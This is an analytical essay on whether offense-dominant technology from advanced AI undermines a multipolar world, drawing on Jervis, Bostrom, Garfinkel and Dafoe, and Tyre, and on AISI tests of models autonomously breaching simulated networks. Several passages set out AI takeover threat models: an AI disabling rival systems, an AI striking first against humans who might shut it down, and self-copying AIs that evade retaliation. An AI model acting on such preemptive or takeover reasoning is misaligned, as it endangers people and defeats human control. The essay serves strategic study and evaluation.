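# Offense-Dominant Technology and the Stability of a World with Several Powerful AI Systems

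## The question, and the terms needed to ask it

Offense-dominant technology makes attacking much easier or cheaper than defending. Strategists first worried about it in connection with forts, railways and missiles. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now have the same worry about weapons that do not exist yet, because some expect advanced AI to produce many new weapons quickly and give them to several powers at once. If those weapons favor the attacker, can several powers keep a lasting peace, or does one of them have to end up in control?

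The pessimistic answer runs in four steps:

1. Advanced AI produces weapons that favor attack.
2. Each power then gains by striking first.
3. No pact survives that incentive. (A pact here is any arrangement between powerful actors whose purpose is to prevent violence between them, from a ceasefire to a jointly built governing system.)
4. So a world of several powers ends in war or under one ruler.

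Each step can fail. New weapons might help defenders as much as attackers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from an AI far smarter than any human. Even if attacking is easy, a first strike might still be a bad idea because the victim can hit back. A pact might hold if its members can detect cheating, or if AI lets them make binding promises that governments cannot make today. And several powers might settle into a standoff without war or one of them ruling the others.

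The argument fails if any one of its steps is false, but war could still break out for other reasons. For example, a power that expects to decline may prefer fighting now to bargaining from weakness later, whether weapons favor offense or defense.

### One power or several

A world is multipolar if several actors hold comparable power, and unipolar if a single actor holds decisive power. Usage in the AI literature is looser. *Multipolar Scenarios*, an AI Alignment Forum entry by Raemon and Dakara, counts any scenario in which no single AI or agent takes over the world, which would include a world with one power well ahead of the rest. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) requires AI systems of roughly equivalent power, but accepts either a fairly stable equilibrium or just a long period of coexistence. The difference between these two outcomes matters here because long coexistence is easier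 to achieve than a stable equilibrium.

The alternative is usually called a singleton, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, but so would a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background rules and otherwise leaves people alone, or a moral code that spreads until everyone finds it worthwhile to follow and enforce.

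A treaty organization with enough power to stop any member from breaking away is therefore a singleton too. This makes the last step of the pessimistic argument less clear. If the powers jointly build an authority that none of them can defy, they create a singleton in Bostrom's sense without anyone conquering anyone else. Some proposals for keeping peace among many powers are therefore proposals for reaching a singleton by consent.

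Whether a singleton would be good is a separate question. Bostrom thinks it could end arms races and solve other coordination problems that independent powers may be unable to solve, but he points out that a bad one would ruin the whole civilization, with no neighbors left to overtake it, intervene, or receive its emigrants. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in a draft paper on how many superintelligences to expect, lean toward preferring several. They imagine that each new power-seeking AI has a one in ten chance of sharing humanity's values. If one system defeats all the others, humanity's future depends on that single chance. If a large population of systems survives, about a tenth of them will share humanity's values, and humans might gain some further influence by joining coalitions, as small states do.

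However, they acknowledge that drawn-out conflict among the systems could kill humans as bystanders, and that if such conflict is likely enough, the single gamble might be safer. Friendly systems in the minority are also useful only if the unfriendly majority cannot simply destroy them, which depends on how easy it is to attack. So the case for preferring many powers depends partly on whether offense is dominant.

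The usual account of how one power would come out on top is that it gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate all rivals. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* required a lead sufficient for "complete world domination", and later writers have tried to make the definition more exact. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) requires the holder to have an effective countermeasure to every possible move by an opponent. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, require the holder to be able to get its way across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely. They doubt that such a lead is achievable, because the holder would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below the level of unacceptable disaster, and that would require several demanding technical conditions to hold at once.

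These definitions are strict enough that a country could be years ahead in AI and still lack a decisive advantage. A country could also have one and not use it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose adherents would use the advantage to stop every other AI program by force. It also notes that the winner of such a race might not stay stable at home. A pivotal act is a smaller version of the idea, a single action that the holder of an early powerful AI takes to prevent others from building dangerous rivals.

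A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. It goes beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. An intent-aligned AI tries to do what the people directing it want, whatever their aims. Two hostile governments would still be hostile if both had perfectly intent-aligned systems, and Rendall and colleagues expect states and leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's. Solving the technical problem of control would therefore not refute the four-step argument in cases where the conflict is between people.

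### Who the powers could be

The "powers" in this debate could be states with AI systems, companies, AI systems acting for themselves, or humanity on one side and AI systems on the other. Writers often shift between these meanings, and the steps of the argument are not equally strong for each.

Most policy writing is about states. The forum post *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, for instance, treats nations as the actors and finds three stable outcomes: one dominant nation, several nations in balance, or existential catastrophe. Threats of retaliation are most credible between states. The United States and China, which lead AI development, both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war to stop the other from doing research that looks harmless. They make an exception for a visible "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly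 improve their successors. A government that saw one happening in a rival country might take the kind of risk the United States took in the Cuban missile crisis.

The companies that build AI systems have no armies and are subject to courts and police. While that remains true, a violent first strike by one company on another is not a serious prospect. Rivalry between companies can still frighten governments. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts interpreted AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that reached superhuman play at the board game Go. The analysts treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. New weapons could therefore lead the states that host these companies to strike first, even if they don't lead the companies to do so.

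Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that the first sufficiently capable AI system acting on its own behalf would have reason to disable any later system that could obstruct its plans, and that later systems would prepare defenses for the same reason. This requires only that the systems have plans that other powerful agents could obstruct, not that they are malicious.

The most lopsided pairing is between humans and AI systems. Humans may fear that an AI will gain the upper hand, while the AI expects humans to shut it down. Rendall and colleagues note that both may then have an incentive to strike first, even though both would prefer to cooperate. On their account, humans could only hope to stop a hostile system before it reached superintelligence, so delay would put them at a disadvantage. A system that can copy itself across the internet may also survive an attack that would destroy a human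 government. The threat of nuclear retaliation helps stabilize relations between two states, but it is a poor deterrent against an opponent whose copies run on computers in one's own cities.

How readily a power reacts to a possible threat depends in large part on what losses it could survive. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Jervis (1978) observed that states are harder to kill than people, and that a state that can survive a surprise attack does not have to react to the first ambiguous sign of a threat. Similarly, an AI developer whose whole program sits in a few vulnerable data centers should have more reason to react to ambiguous signs than one that could rebuild.

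### Destroying, conquering and moving first

People who say that a weapon "favors offense" can mean any of three things. The weapon may make it easy to destroy what the other side values. It may make conquest easy, so that an attacker can defeat the other side's forces and keep what it seizes. This is close to what Jervis meant by an offensive advantage. Or it may give a first-strike advantage, meaning that a side is more likely to win if it attacks first than if its opponent does.

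Nuclear weapons show that these are distinct. They can easily destroy cities, and no good defense against them exists. Yet Jervis called the result "a triumph not of the offense, but of deterrence", because an attacker would be destroyed in turn. Two well-armed nuclear states cannot conquer each other without suffering intolerable damage. Whether they gain by moving first depends on where they keep the weapons. The owner of an unprotected missile has a reason to launch it early in a crisis, before the enemy can destroy it, but can wait if the missile is in a hardened silo.

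A small model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts this in symbols. Let $\pi$ be the probability that a first strike wipes out the other side's arsenal before it can reply, $D$ the destruction that follows if the strike fails, and $I$ a cost that the attacker pays either way. Striking first breaks even when the prize is worth

$$V^* = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}.$$

For illustration, let $I = 1$ and $D = 100$. If a first strike has a 90% chance of working, the prize needs to be worth only about 12 to make the attack worthwhile. If the chance is 10%, the prize has to be worth 910. Doubling the destructiveness of the weapons roughly doubles both figures, so more destructive weapons make a first strike less attractive in this model. A first strike becomes more attractive as its chance of disarming the opponent rises.

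The paper also claims that a race to AGI differs from the nuclear standoff because the loser would have no second strike. This follows from the model's assumption that whoever gets an aligned AGI first will dominate the other side in every domain. Anyone who shares Patell and Guest's doubts about decisive advantage will want that assumption defended before accepting the result.

The pessimistic argument depends on two properties of a technology. The step from having weapons to wanting to strike requires an advantage to moving first, and the step from war to a single ruler requires that conquest be possible. A technology that can only destroy provides neither. An engineered plague, for example, might kill on an enormous scale but be useless for taking or holding anything, and a world full of such plagues would be dangerous without moving toward a single ruler.

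### From the security dilemma to the AI race

In 1950 the German scholar John Herz gave the name "security dilemma" to a vicious circle among groups with no common authority above them. Each group gathers power to feel safe, which makes the others feel less safe and prepare for the worst. The competition continues even though none of them may have wanted it.

In the security dilemma, as Jervis explained it, much of what a state does to protect itself leaves other states less safe. Britain needed a navy big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also raid any coast and cut off anyone's trade, so it threatened Britain's neighbors whatever the British intended. Jervis compared this to Rousseau's stag hunt. The hunters will all eat well if they trap a stag together, and they all prefer that outcome, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the rest get nothing. So a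 hunter who merely suspects that another will leave goes after the rabbit himself, and voicing his suspicion makes the others more likely to do the same.

Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack or defense has the advantage, and on whether states can tell offensive arms from defensive ones. This is the theoretical reason for thinking that AI's effect on weapons could determine whether there is peace or war. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, disagrees, arguing that great powers always face the dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete. If he is right, defensive technology would do less for peace than Jervis hoped, and offense dominance would make less difference, because great powers would compete anyway.

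False beliefs about weapons can do damage. In 1914 the armies of Europe thought that whoever moved first would gain an insurmountable advantage, but trenches and machine guns proved them wrong. Rendall and colleagues make the same point about AI, arguing that unjustified fears of a first strike could still make states quick to attack in a crisis.

In a 2005 essay, Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, partly because human societies have kept merging into larger units, from bands to chiefdoms to nation states. Surveillance technology might help this process, and cryptography might hinder it. In a chapter of *Superintelligence* on multipolar scenarios, he asked whether they would last. A second technological leap might still give one of several superintelligent systems a decisive advantage, or the systems might unite by treaty.

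Between 2022 and 2026 the discussion moved from online forums into policy. In October 2022 Steven Byrnes asked on LessWrong what it would take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* urged the free world to win the race, and the same year a commission advising the U.S. Congress recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter one another's bids for dominance. In February 2026 Patell and Guest asked instead how a leading state could convince its rivals that it would not use an advantage to destroy them.

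No AI developer seems to be so far ahead that its rivals can be ignored. If one were, none of this would matter. In 2025 the U.S. government made awards for military uses of AI to four companies: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In September 2026 President Trump insisted that the United States was leading China "and all others", while Rendall and colleagues judged the following month that China did not yet appear intent on racing to superintelligence. Nobody can say with much confidence how wide the gap is, because AI capabilities cannot be counted as planes and missiles can. Patell and Guest warn that a small lead could grow if better AI speeds up the building of still better AI.

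A narrow gap between developers gives the follower time to prepare a defense before the leader can attack, which is why Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat the lag as one of the main factors in whether several powers survive. But in the model of *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), when two states are near parity, they fear a rival's first move more than they fear catastrophe, so they may race even though both acknowledge that the race will probably end in ruin.

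## What makes a technology favor attack

Most later writers start from Jervis's definition that the offense has the advantage when it is "easier to destroy the other's army and take its territory" than to defend one's own. Jervis had land armies in mind, but writers on cyberattacks, missiles and engineered diseases have since applied the idea to conflicts that may involve no army to destroy or territory to take.

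Jervis separated two questions about whether offense has the advantage. The first, which matters mainly for arms races, is whether a state has to spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. The second, which is about first-strike advantage, is whether it is better to attack or to wait, given the forces both sides already have.

Suppose that each of two rival states can cancel a dollar of the other's new forces by spending 50 cents, and always does so. An increase of $10 billion draws a response of $5 billion, then one of $2.5 billion, and the race stops after about $20 billion in total. If canceling a dollar costs $1.50, the first response is $15 billion, the next is $22.5 billion, and the responses keep growing.

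Jervis thought that geography and technology mostly decide which side has the advantage. Anything that makes attackers travel farther, slows them down or leaves them exposed helps the defender. The British statesman Arthur Balfour valued Afghanistan because it had few roads and no railroads, which kept Russia from using its larger army against India. Russia built its railroads with a wider gauge than its neighbors used, which made it harder to supply an invasion in either direction.

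Technology shifts the advantage back and forth between attack and defense, sometimes over centuries and sometimes within a single campaign. Jervis cites the historian John Nef, who found that European fortresses grew stronger faster than the means of destroying them from the twelfth century to the late thirteenth, that firearms overcame them at the end of the fifteenth, and that defenders regained much of their advantage in the seventeenth.

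### Four worlds

Jervis's second variable is whether the weapons and policies that protect a state also enable it to attack. Combining this with the first variable gives four possible worlds:

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors, and attacking is the best way to protect what they have. | The security dilemma remains, but states of similar strength can usually all be secure at once. |
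| **States can tell them apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression can still succeed. Peaceful states get some warning of it. | Doubly stable. Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive arms. |

In most periods of history, attacking has usually been harder than defending, but the armies and mobile guns that support a fortress can also support an invasion, so it is hard to tell whether a state is preparing to attack. Europe's leaders before 1914 acted as if attack had the advantage and offensive and defensive preparations looked alike. Jervis thinks that if they had understood their weapons, they would have seen that defense had the advantage and that the two kinds of preparation could be told apart.

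If states can tell offensive forces from defensive ones, peaceful states can recognize one another. They also get warning of aggression, because an aggressor has to build offensive weapons first. And they can agree to ban or limit those weapons. In the naval agreements of 1922, Japan accepted a fleet three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. As a result, Japan's fleet was too small to beat the American navy far from Japan, and the American navy had no protected bases from which to attack Japan.

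Such treaties have been rare. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat who took part in disarmament talks between the world wars, said that whether a weapon was offensive depended on which end of it you were looking at. Blagden (2021) notes in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* that offensive realists (theorists who expect states to seek power whenever they can) think it hopeless to read a state's intentions from its forces, because aggressors have good reason to mislead.

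Software is also hard to classify as offensive or defensive, because a program that searches for security flaws works the same way whether its owner wants to patch them or exploit them. An outsider who learned only that a rival had built an excellent program of this kind would know very little about how the rival meant to use it.

### The balance as a ratio of costs

Economists and strategists have tried to measure how much easier a technology makes attack than defense. Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (1998) defines the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker needs $3 million of forces to overcome $1 million of defending forces, the balance is 3:1. A high ratio means that defense has the advantage, and a ratio below one means that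 offense does.

It is tempting to treat this ratio as a fixed property of an era's weapons, so that if $3 million beats $1 million, $6 million must beat $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that this is often false. They start from a function $F(A, D)$, which gives the success an attacker can expect after investing $A$ against a defender who has invested $D$. The balance at a given level of defense is then

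$$R(D) = \frac{D}{\text{the smallest } A \text{ that gives the chosen level of success}}.$$

They put the defender's spending, $D$, on top, which reverses Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio, so a higher ratio, $R$, means an easier attack. Importantly, $R$ depends on $D$. A wall along half a border is nearly useless because an attacker can go around it, so paying for the other half much more than doubles the wall's value. France's fortified Maginot Line did not extend along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap in its successful 1940 invasion. If both countries had spent twice as much, France might have done better.

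Their model of an invasion shows how this works. An attacker can strike at any of several points along a front, but only so many troops can usefully fit at each. In an example with ten points, the attacker needs twice the defender's numbers at a point to break through, and each army is measured in units of the largest force that fits at one point. If both armies have 1 unit, the attacker can concentrate everything at one point while the defender is spread over ten, and 0.8 units get through. If both have 2 or 3 units, 1.2 get through. With 4 units each, 0.8 get through, and with 5 or more, none do, because the defender then has at least half a unit at every point and the attacker can fit no more than 1.

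When both sides invest more, the attacker benefits at first by exploiting gaps in the defense, and the defender benefits later by filling them. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern "offensive-then-defensive scaling". In 1991, Stephen Biddle and colleagues built a much more detailed invasion model, with several dozen parameters, that predicts the same pattern.

### An example with 100 software flaws

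The same thing can happen in the search for software flaws. An attacker wants "zero days", flaws that the defender doesn't know about and so has not patched. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a program has 100 flaws, and that attacker and defender each find any given flaw independently with probability $q$. The defender patches every flaw it finds. The chance that the attacker finds a particular flaw and the defender misses it is $q(1-q)$, so the chance that the attacker ends up with at least one unpatched flaw is

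$$1 - (1 - q(1-q))^{100}.$$

If both sides are poor at finding flaws, with $q = 0.01$, this comes to about 63%. It rises to nearly 100% at $q = 0.5$ and falls to 9.5% at $q = 0.999$. So as both sides improve together, the attacker benefits at first and the defender benefits later.

However, the defender gains little until $q$ is very close to 1. When both sides find 99 of every 100 flaws ($q = 0.99$), the attacker's chance is still 63%, the same as when both find only 1 in 100 ($q = 0.01$), because $q(1-q)$ is the same for both values.

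The defender is somewhat better off if the number of flaws matters and not just whether one exists. Garfinkel and Dafoe measure success by the average number of zero days the attacker acquires, which in the example peaks at 25 when $q = 0.5$ and falls to about 1 at $q = 0.99$. That drop would help the defender a great deal if the attacker needed a chain of several flaws, as the makers of Stuxnet did, but it would help little if one flaw were enough. (Stuxnet, the American and Israeli program that attacked an Iranian nuclear facility, exploited four zero days in Windows.)

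The example leaves out a good deal:

- The two sides may not search independently. If both run similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, and this helps the defender, because a flaw that both sides know about gets patched. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that highly optimized tools might overlap more than human searchers do.
- Programmers keep adding new flaws. Defenders only win in the long run if they find most of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appear.
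- The two sides may not be equally good. If the defender reaches $q = 0.999$ while the attacker stays at 0.5, the attacker's chance drops to about 5%.
- Finding a flaw doesn't patch every computer that has it. An attacker can still use a known flaw against anyone who hasn't installed the update.
- Holding a flaw is only the start of an attack. The attacker still has to get in, avoid detection and do something useful once inside.

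Garfinkel and Dafoe checked some of these complications, including overlapping discoveries and diminishing returns to effort, and found that reasonable adjustments did not remove the basic pattern.

Not every kind of conflict follows it, though. In a standard model of missile defense, an attacker fires $A$ missiles at a ship and the defender divides $D$ interceptors evenly among them. If each interceptor works with probability $P$, and a missile that gets through hits with probability $Q$, the expected number of hits is

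$$Q \cdot A \cdot (1-P)^{D/A}.$$

If a ship has one interceptor per incoming missile, interceptors work 80% of the time, and half of the missiles that get through hit the ship, then ten missiles score one hit on average and a hundred score ten. Equal growth on both sides therefore helps only the attacker. The defender could reverse this by filling the sky with interceptors, but they would get in one another's way. Drones might do better, because they can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider it plausible but far from certain that a large enough swarm of defending drones could fill the space around a target.

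This matters for AI because copying software and building cheap robots act much like an increase in spending by everyone. The balance between attack and defense can change without any new kind of weapon, because a country and its rivals can search more code or launch more drones. Whether the change favors attack or defense depends on the kind of conflict and on how much the two sides have already invested.

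### Whether one weak domain is enough

So far each kind of conflict has had its own balance between attack and defense, but a superintelligence, or a state with one, could choose among many kinds. Eli Tyre takes up this problem in *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, a forum post on when preventing a dangerous AI would require a pivotal act. He begins with Eliezer Yudkowsky's scenario in which a superintelligence orders proteins by mail, tricks someone into mixing them, builds microscopic machines and kills everyone at once. Tyre argues that three features of this weapon make it necessary to stop the AI before anyone turns it on.

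Tiny attacking machines favor offense over defense because they are easier to build than machines that reliably defeat them. If both were equally easy to build, building defenses would make at least as much sense as striking first.

It also rewards intelligence more than material resources. Tyre imagines two AIs fighting with fleets of drones, one with a "smartness" of 100 and the other 150, and asks how many extra drones the weaker one would need to make the fight even. If it would need only a few, humans and weaker AIs could hold off a smarter system by keeping control of more factories and computers. If no realistic number would be enough, even a slightly smarter opponent is very dangerous.

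A technology also favors attack when it costs little to use, perhaps a few hundred dollars. Nuclear weapons need scarce uranium and a long, difficult development program, so only about nine countries have them. The world would have had little hope of limiting them if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with an electric current, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass.

Tyre combines these into a single condition, saying that a pivotal act is needed if conflict between powerful AI systems is decided by a weapon that favors either offense or intelligence, and that someone can develop and deploy cheaply or quietly. A devastating weapon that is expensive and easy to see does not meet the condition, because governments have some chance of banning it. They would still have to foresee the weapon and agree on a ban before anyone builds it, and Tyre thinks such an arrangement would be unstable.

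He nevertheless expects the condition to hold, because of what he calls adverse selection. The attacker picks the domain, and the defender has to fight there. If biology, cyberspace and the air all favor the defender but one obscure technology favors the attacker, the attacker will use that one, so the overall balance is the balance in the defender's worst domain.

The arithmetic is similar to the software flaw example. Suppose there are 20 possible domains of attack and each independently has a 5% chance of favoring offense. The chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. Tyre adds that new technology keeps creating domains. Even if the first AI systems capable of advanced science appear in a world that favors defense, he expects the next generation, perhaps only months later, to change the odds again.

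The argument assumes that winning in one domain means winning the war, which the arithmetic does not show. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, it assumes that an attack as a whole succeeds if it succeeds anywhere. This is reasonable for a weapon that kills everyone, but doubtful for most weapons.

A reader of Tyre's post objected that few weapons in history have strongly favored offense, and that those that did usually dominated only one part of a war. German submarines severely disrupted Allied shipping in the Atlantic during the First World War, but Germany still lost. Russia could choose among many ways of attacking Ukraine, but none gave it the quick victory that adverse selection seems to predict.

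Tyre says he is unsure what to make of this. One of his two replies is that attackers usually want to conquer or take things, and rarely want to annihilate the other side. If Russia had wanted only to destroy Ukraine, its nuclear weapons would have been enough. Tyre suspects that AI systems might be more willing to annihilate their opponents if they fight to remove future competitors rather than to seize what those competitors have now.

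Under this reply, the claim that some weapon can always destroy still holds, but it applies to considerably fewer attackers. An attacker that has to rule, trade with or live near its target cannot use just any weapon, and neither can one that faces retaliation. Adverse selection is therefore strongest for an AI system that wants nothing from its victims and doesn't fear retaliation. It is much weaker for states, which usually want something from their neighbors.

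Tyre's second reply is that history may be a biased sample. If one side has an overwhelming advantage, the war ends quickly or never starts, so the wars people remember are those between fairly evenly matched sides. That may be true, but it gives no reason to think that the missing cases favored attackers, because wars that never started because defense was too strong would be missing too.

Tyre also considers the case where no system can win suddenly because software is patched and manipulation is easy to detect. A smarter system could still build up wealth over months or years, by trading or selling better products, until it was also materially superior. Strong defenses would give others time to notice and respond, which they would not have in a sudden attack.

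### Whether there is one balance to measure

Skeptics doubt that anyone can measure the offense-defense balance, or that it is a single quantity. Jervis himself admitted that there is no simple way to determine whether offense or defense is dominant. After the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, early analyses concluded that cheap missiles had restored the defense's advantage, because a $20,000 missile could destroy a tank worth half a million. Further study cast doubt on this, and some four years later Jervis could not reach a firm judgment. Since experts can disagree about a war that has already happened, estimates for weapons nobody has built should have very wide margins of error.

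An essay on AI and biotechnology from The Course Correct makes the other objection, that the balance between offense and defense differs for each pair of countries, each direction of attack and each objective. It illustrates this with invented countries. To seize half of mountainous Nationplace, Countryland would have to spend three times as much as Nationplace would spend to stop it, a balance of 3:1 in favor of defense. If Countryland tried to seize all of Nationplace, the balance might be only 1:1, because Nationplace has too few people to defend everything. If Nationplace attacked Countryland, which is flat and exposed, the balance might be 1:6 in favor of offense.

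When nobody knows in advance who will attack, the essay multiplies the balances for the two directions of attack, a measure it takes from Glaser and Kaufmann. Here 3:1 times 1:6 gives 1:2, and the essay concludes that both countries have an incentive to attack. The arithmetic shows only that offense costs less than defense for at least one of them. But one such country may be enough to start a war, and Nationplace's strong mountain defenses do not remove that risk.

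A better defense can make things worse. The third country, Stateground, has secretly stockpiled a contagious biological weapon but doesn't use it for fear that the disease would spread back across the border. Countryland then builds impenetrable walls against both neighbors. The walls keep out Nationplace's army, but they also keep the disease inside Countryland, so Stateground can now use its weapon more safely. The essay argues against the idea that speeding up "defensive" technologies will make the world safer almost automatically. It does favor some defensive work, if the people doing it consider how every likely opponent would respond.

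This objection is consistent with Tyre, who also thinks there are many balances. If anything, Stateground's weapon is an example of adverse selection. But the objection does count against calling AI offense-dominant in general, without saying who would attack whom, with what and for what purpose. For example, Tyre calls nuclear weapons strongly offense-dominant, whereas Jervis treats their effect as equivalent to an advantage for the defense, because a state can protect its ability to retaliate for much less than its rival would spend trying to destroy it.

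### Whether the balance predicts war

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera, a leading defender of offense-defense theory, argued in 1998 that wars are more common when conquest is easy or leaders believe that it is. He pointed to patterns in modern Europe, ancient China and the United States. But he used "offense dominant" loosely, for any era in which conquest is easier than usual, even if defending is still easier than attacking.

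Other scholars doubted the idea of an offense-defense balance. Jack Levy had already concluded in 1984 that it was too vague to be useful in theoretical analysis. Keir Lieber examined innovations such as railroads and tanks and found that the balance explained little about when states went to war. Stephen Biddle argued that how an army uses its forces matters more than which weapons it owns, so one army can break through where another with the same technology is slaughtered.

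The two world wars show why the dispute is hard to settle. The outbreak of war in 1914 counts against the theory if the balance means what the weapons could do, but supports it if the balance means what leaders believed. Jervis thinks beliefs drove the decisions, but he concedes that the theory cannot easily explain how the same powers avoided war in several earlier crises. In the 1930s Britain and France expected defense to dominate and behaved cautiously, as the theory predicts. Germany wanted to overturn the existing order and looked for tactics to get around the defense.

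Some theorists even think that a strong offense could reduce war. James Fearon suggests in a draft paper that an advantage for offense on land makes the outcome of a war less predictable, and so might deter cautious leaders from starting one. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite the paper but take no side in the dispute.

*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* gives another reason to doubt that a greater advantage for offense is always worse. In its model, two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage, because a few weapons are enough to keep the peace. When offense has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be short and small and to do relatively little damage. The states do worst between these extremes, because they need large arsenals to deter attacks and any war that breaks out is large.

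If the model is right, a modest improvement in defense could leave states worse off when attack starts with a strong advantage. But the model's comparison assumes that a quick war does little damage. That may be true when a border province changes hands in a week, but not when a weapon kills most of the losing side in a day.

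## Whether AI favors attack: evidence from cyber, biology and nuclear forces

AI systems can now attack computer networks on their own, at least in simulations. The evidence that they help people make biological weapons is weaker. Hardly any public test results exist for nuclear forces, so the debate rests mostly on physics and engineering.

### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated networks called cyber ranges for AI agents to attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network in which the agent has to steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) divides the task into 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. An attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

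In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished a simulated cyberattack that no model had finished before. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the attack would take a human about 20 hours. The model completed 22 steps of it on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had also solved "Cooling Tower", a cyber range focused on industrial systems that the earlier version had failed to solve.

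Both ranges are easy targets in some ways. Nobody defends them, they lack security tools that many companies use, and an agent starts with access to the network and faces no penalty for setting off an alarm.

AISI then built harder ranges. One of them, "Zero Energy", imitates a company doing sensitive research, and AISI published its results in December 2026. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes separate networks for corporate work, management and research, with protected internal traffic and automated security software. The designers did not build in a route to the goal, so the agents had to find one themselves. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure, and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it.

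The table shows how often each model finished. The Zero Energy counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Range | Model | Completed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (April) | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones (May) | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones (May) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (May) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
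| Zero Energy (December) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy (December) | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy (December) | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The spring tests included too few attempts to rank the models. Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) had reported GPT-5.5's first result as 2 of 10. The December results are much clearer, because both Astra models succeeded in every completed run and their predecessor never did.

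These results still come with caveats. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) states that AISI switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. The network had no security team to respond to an intrusion, and a setup mistake let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. However, AISI regards the results as a floor, since better tools, a larger budget or human help could improve them.

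Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the test as proof that AI can evade a capable security team or reliably break into any hardened organization. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, he also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

OpenAI had already classed GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity in September, one level above "High" in its risk framework. AISI's findings support that judgment for both Astra models, according to the Romanian news site cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*. But the classification concerns the harm a model could do, and doesn't weigh that against how much the model could help defenders.

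Another outside evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, was more reserved. It reported that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws but did not successfully attack fully hardened targets. AISI also describes Zero Energy as hardened, so the two evaluators evidently use the word for different levels of defense. Irregular gave Astra 100% for finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the score for evading detection rose only from 51% to 52%. If that holds more generally, models have recently improved much more at getting into networks than at staying hidden there.

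### How quickly the ability is growing

AISI also estimates the length of cyber tasks that a model can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. For example, it estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. The first rate would multiply the length by nearly three in a year, and the second by nearly six. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

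These tasks can no longer show how much better the newest models are. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep models comparable. Without that limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon.

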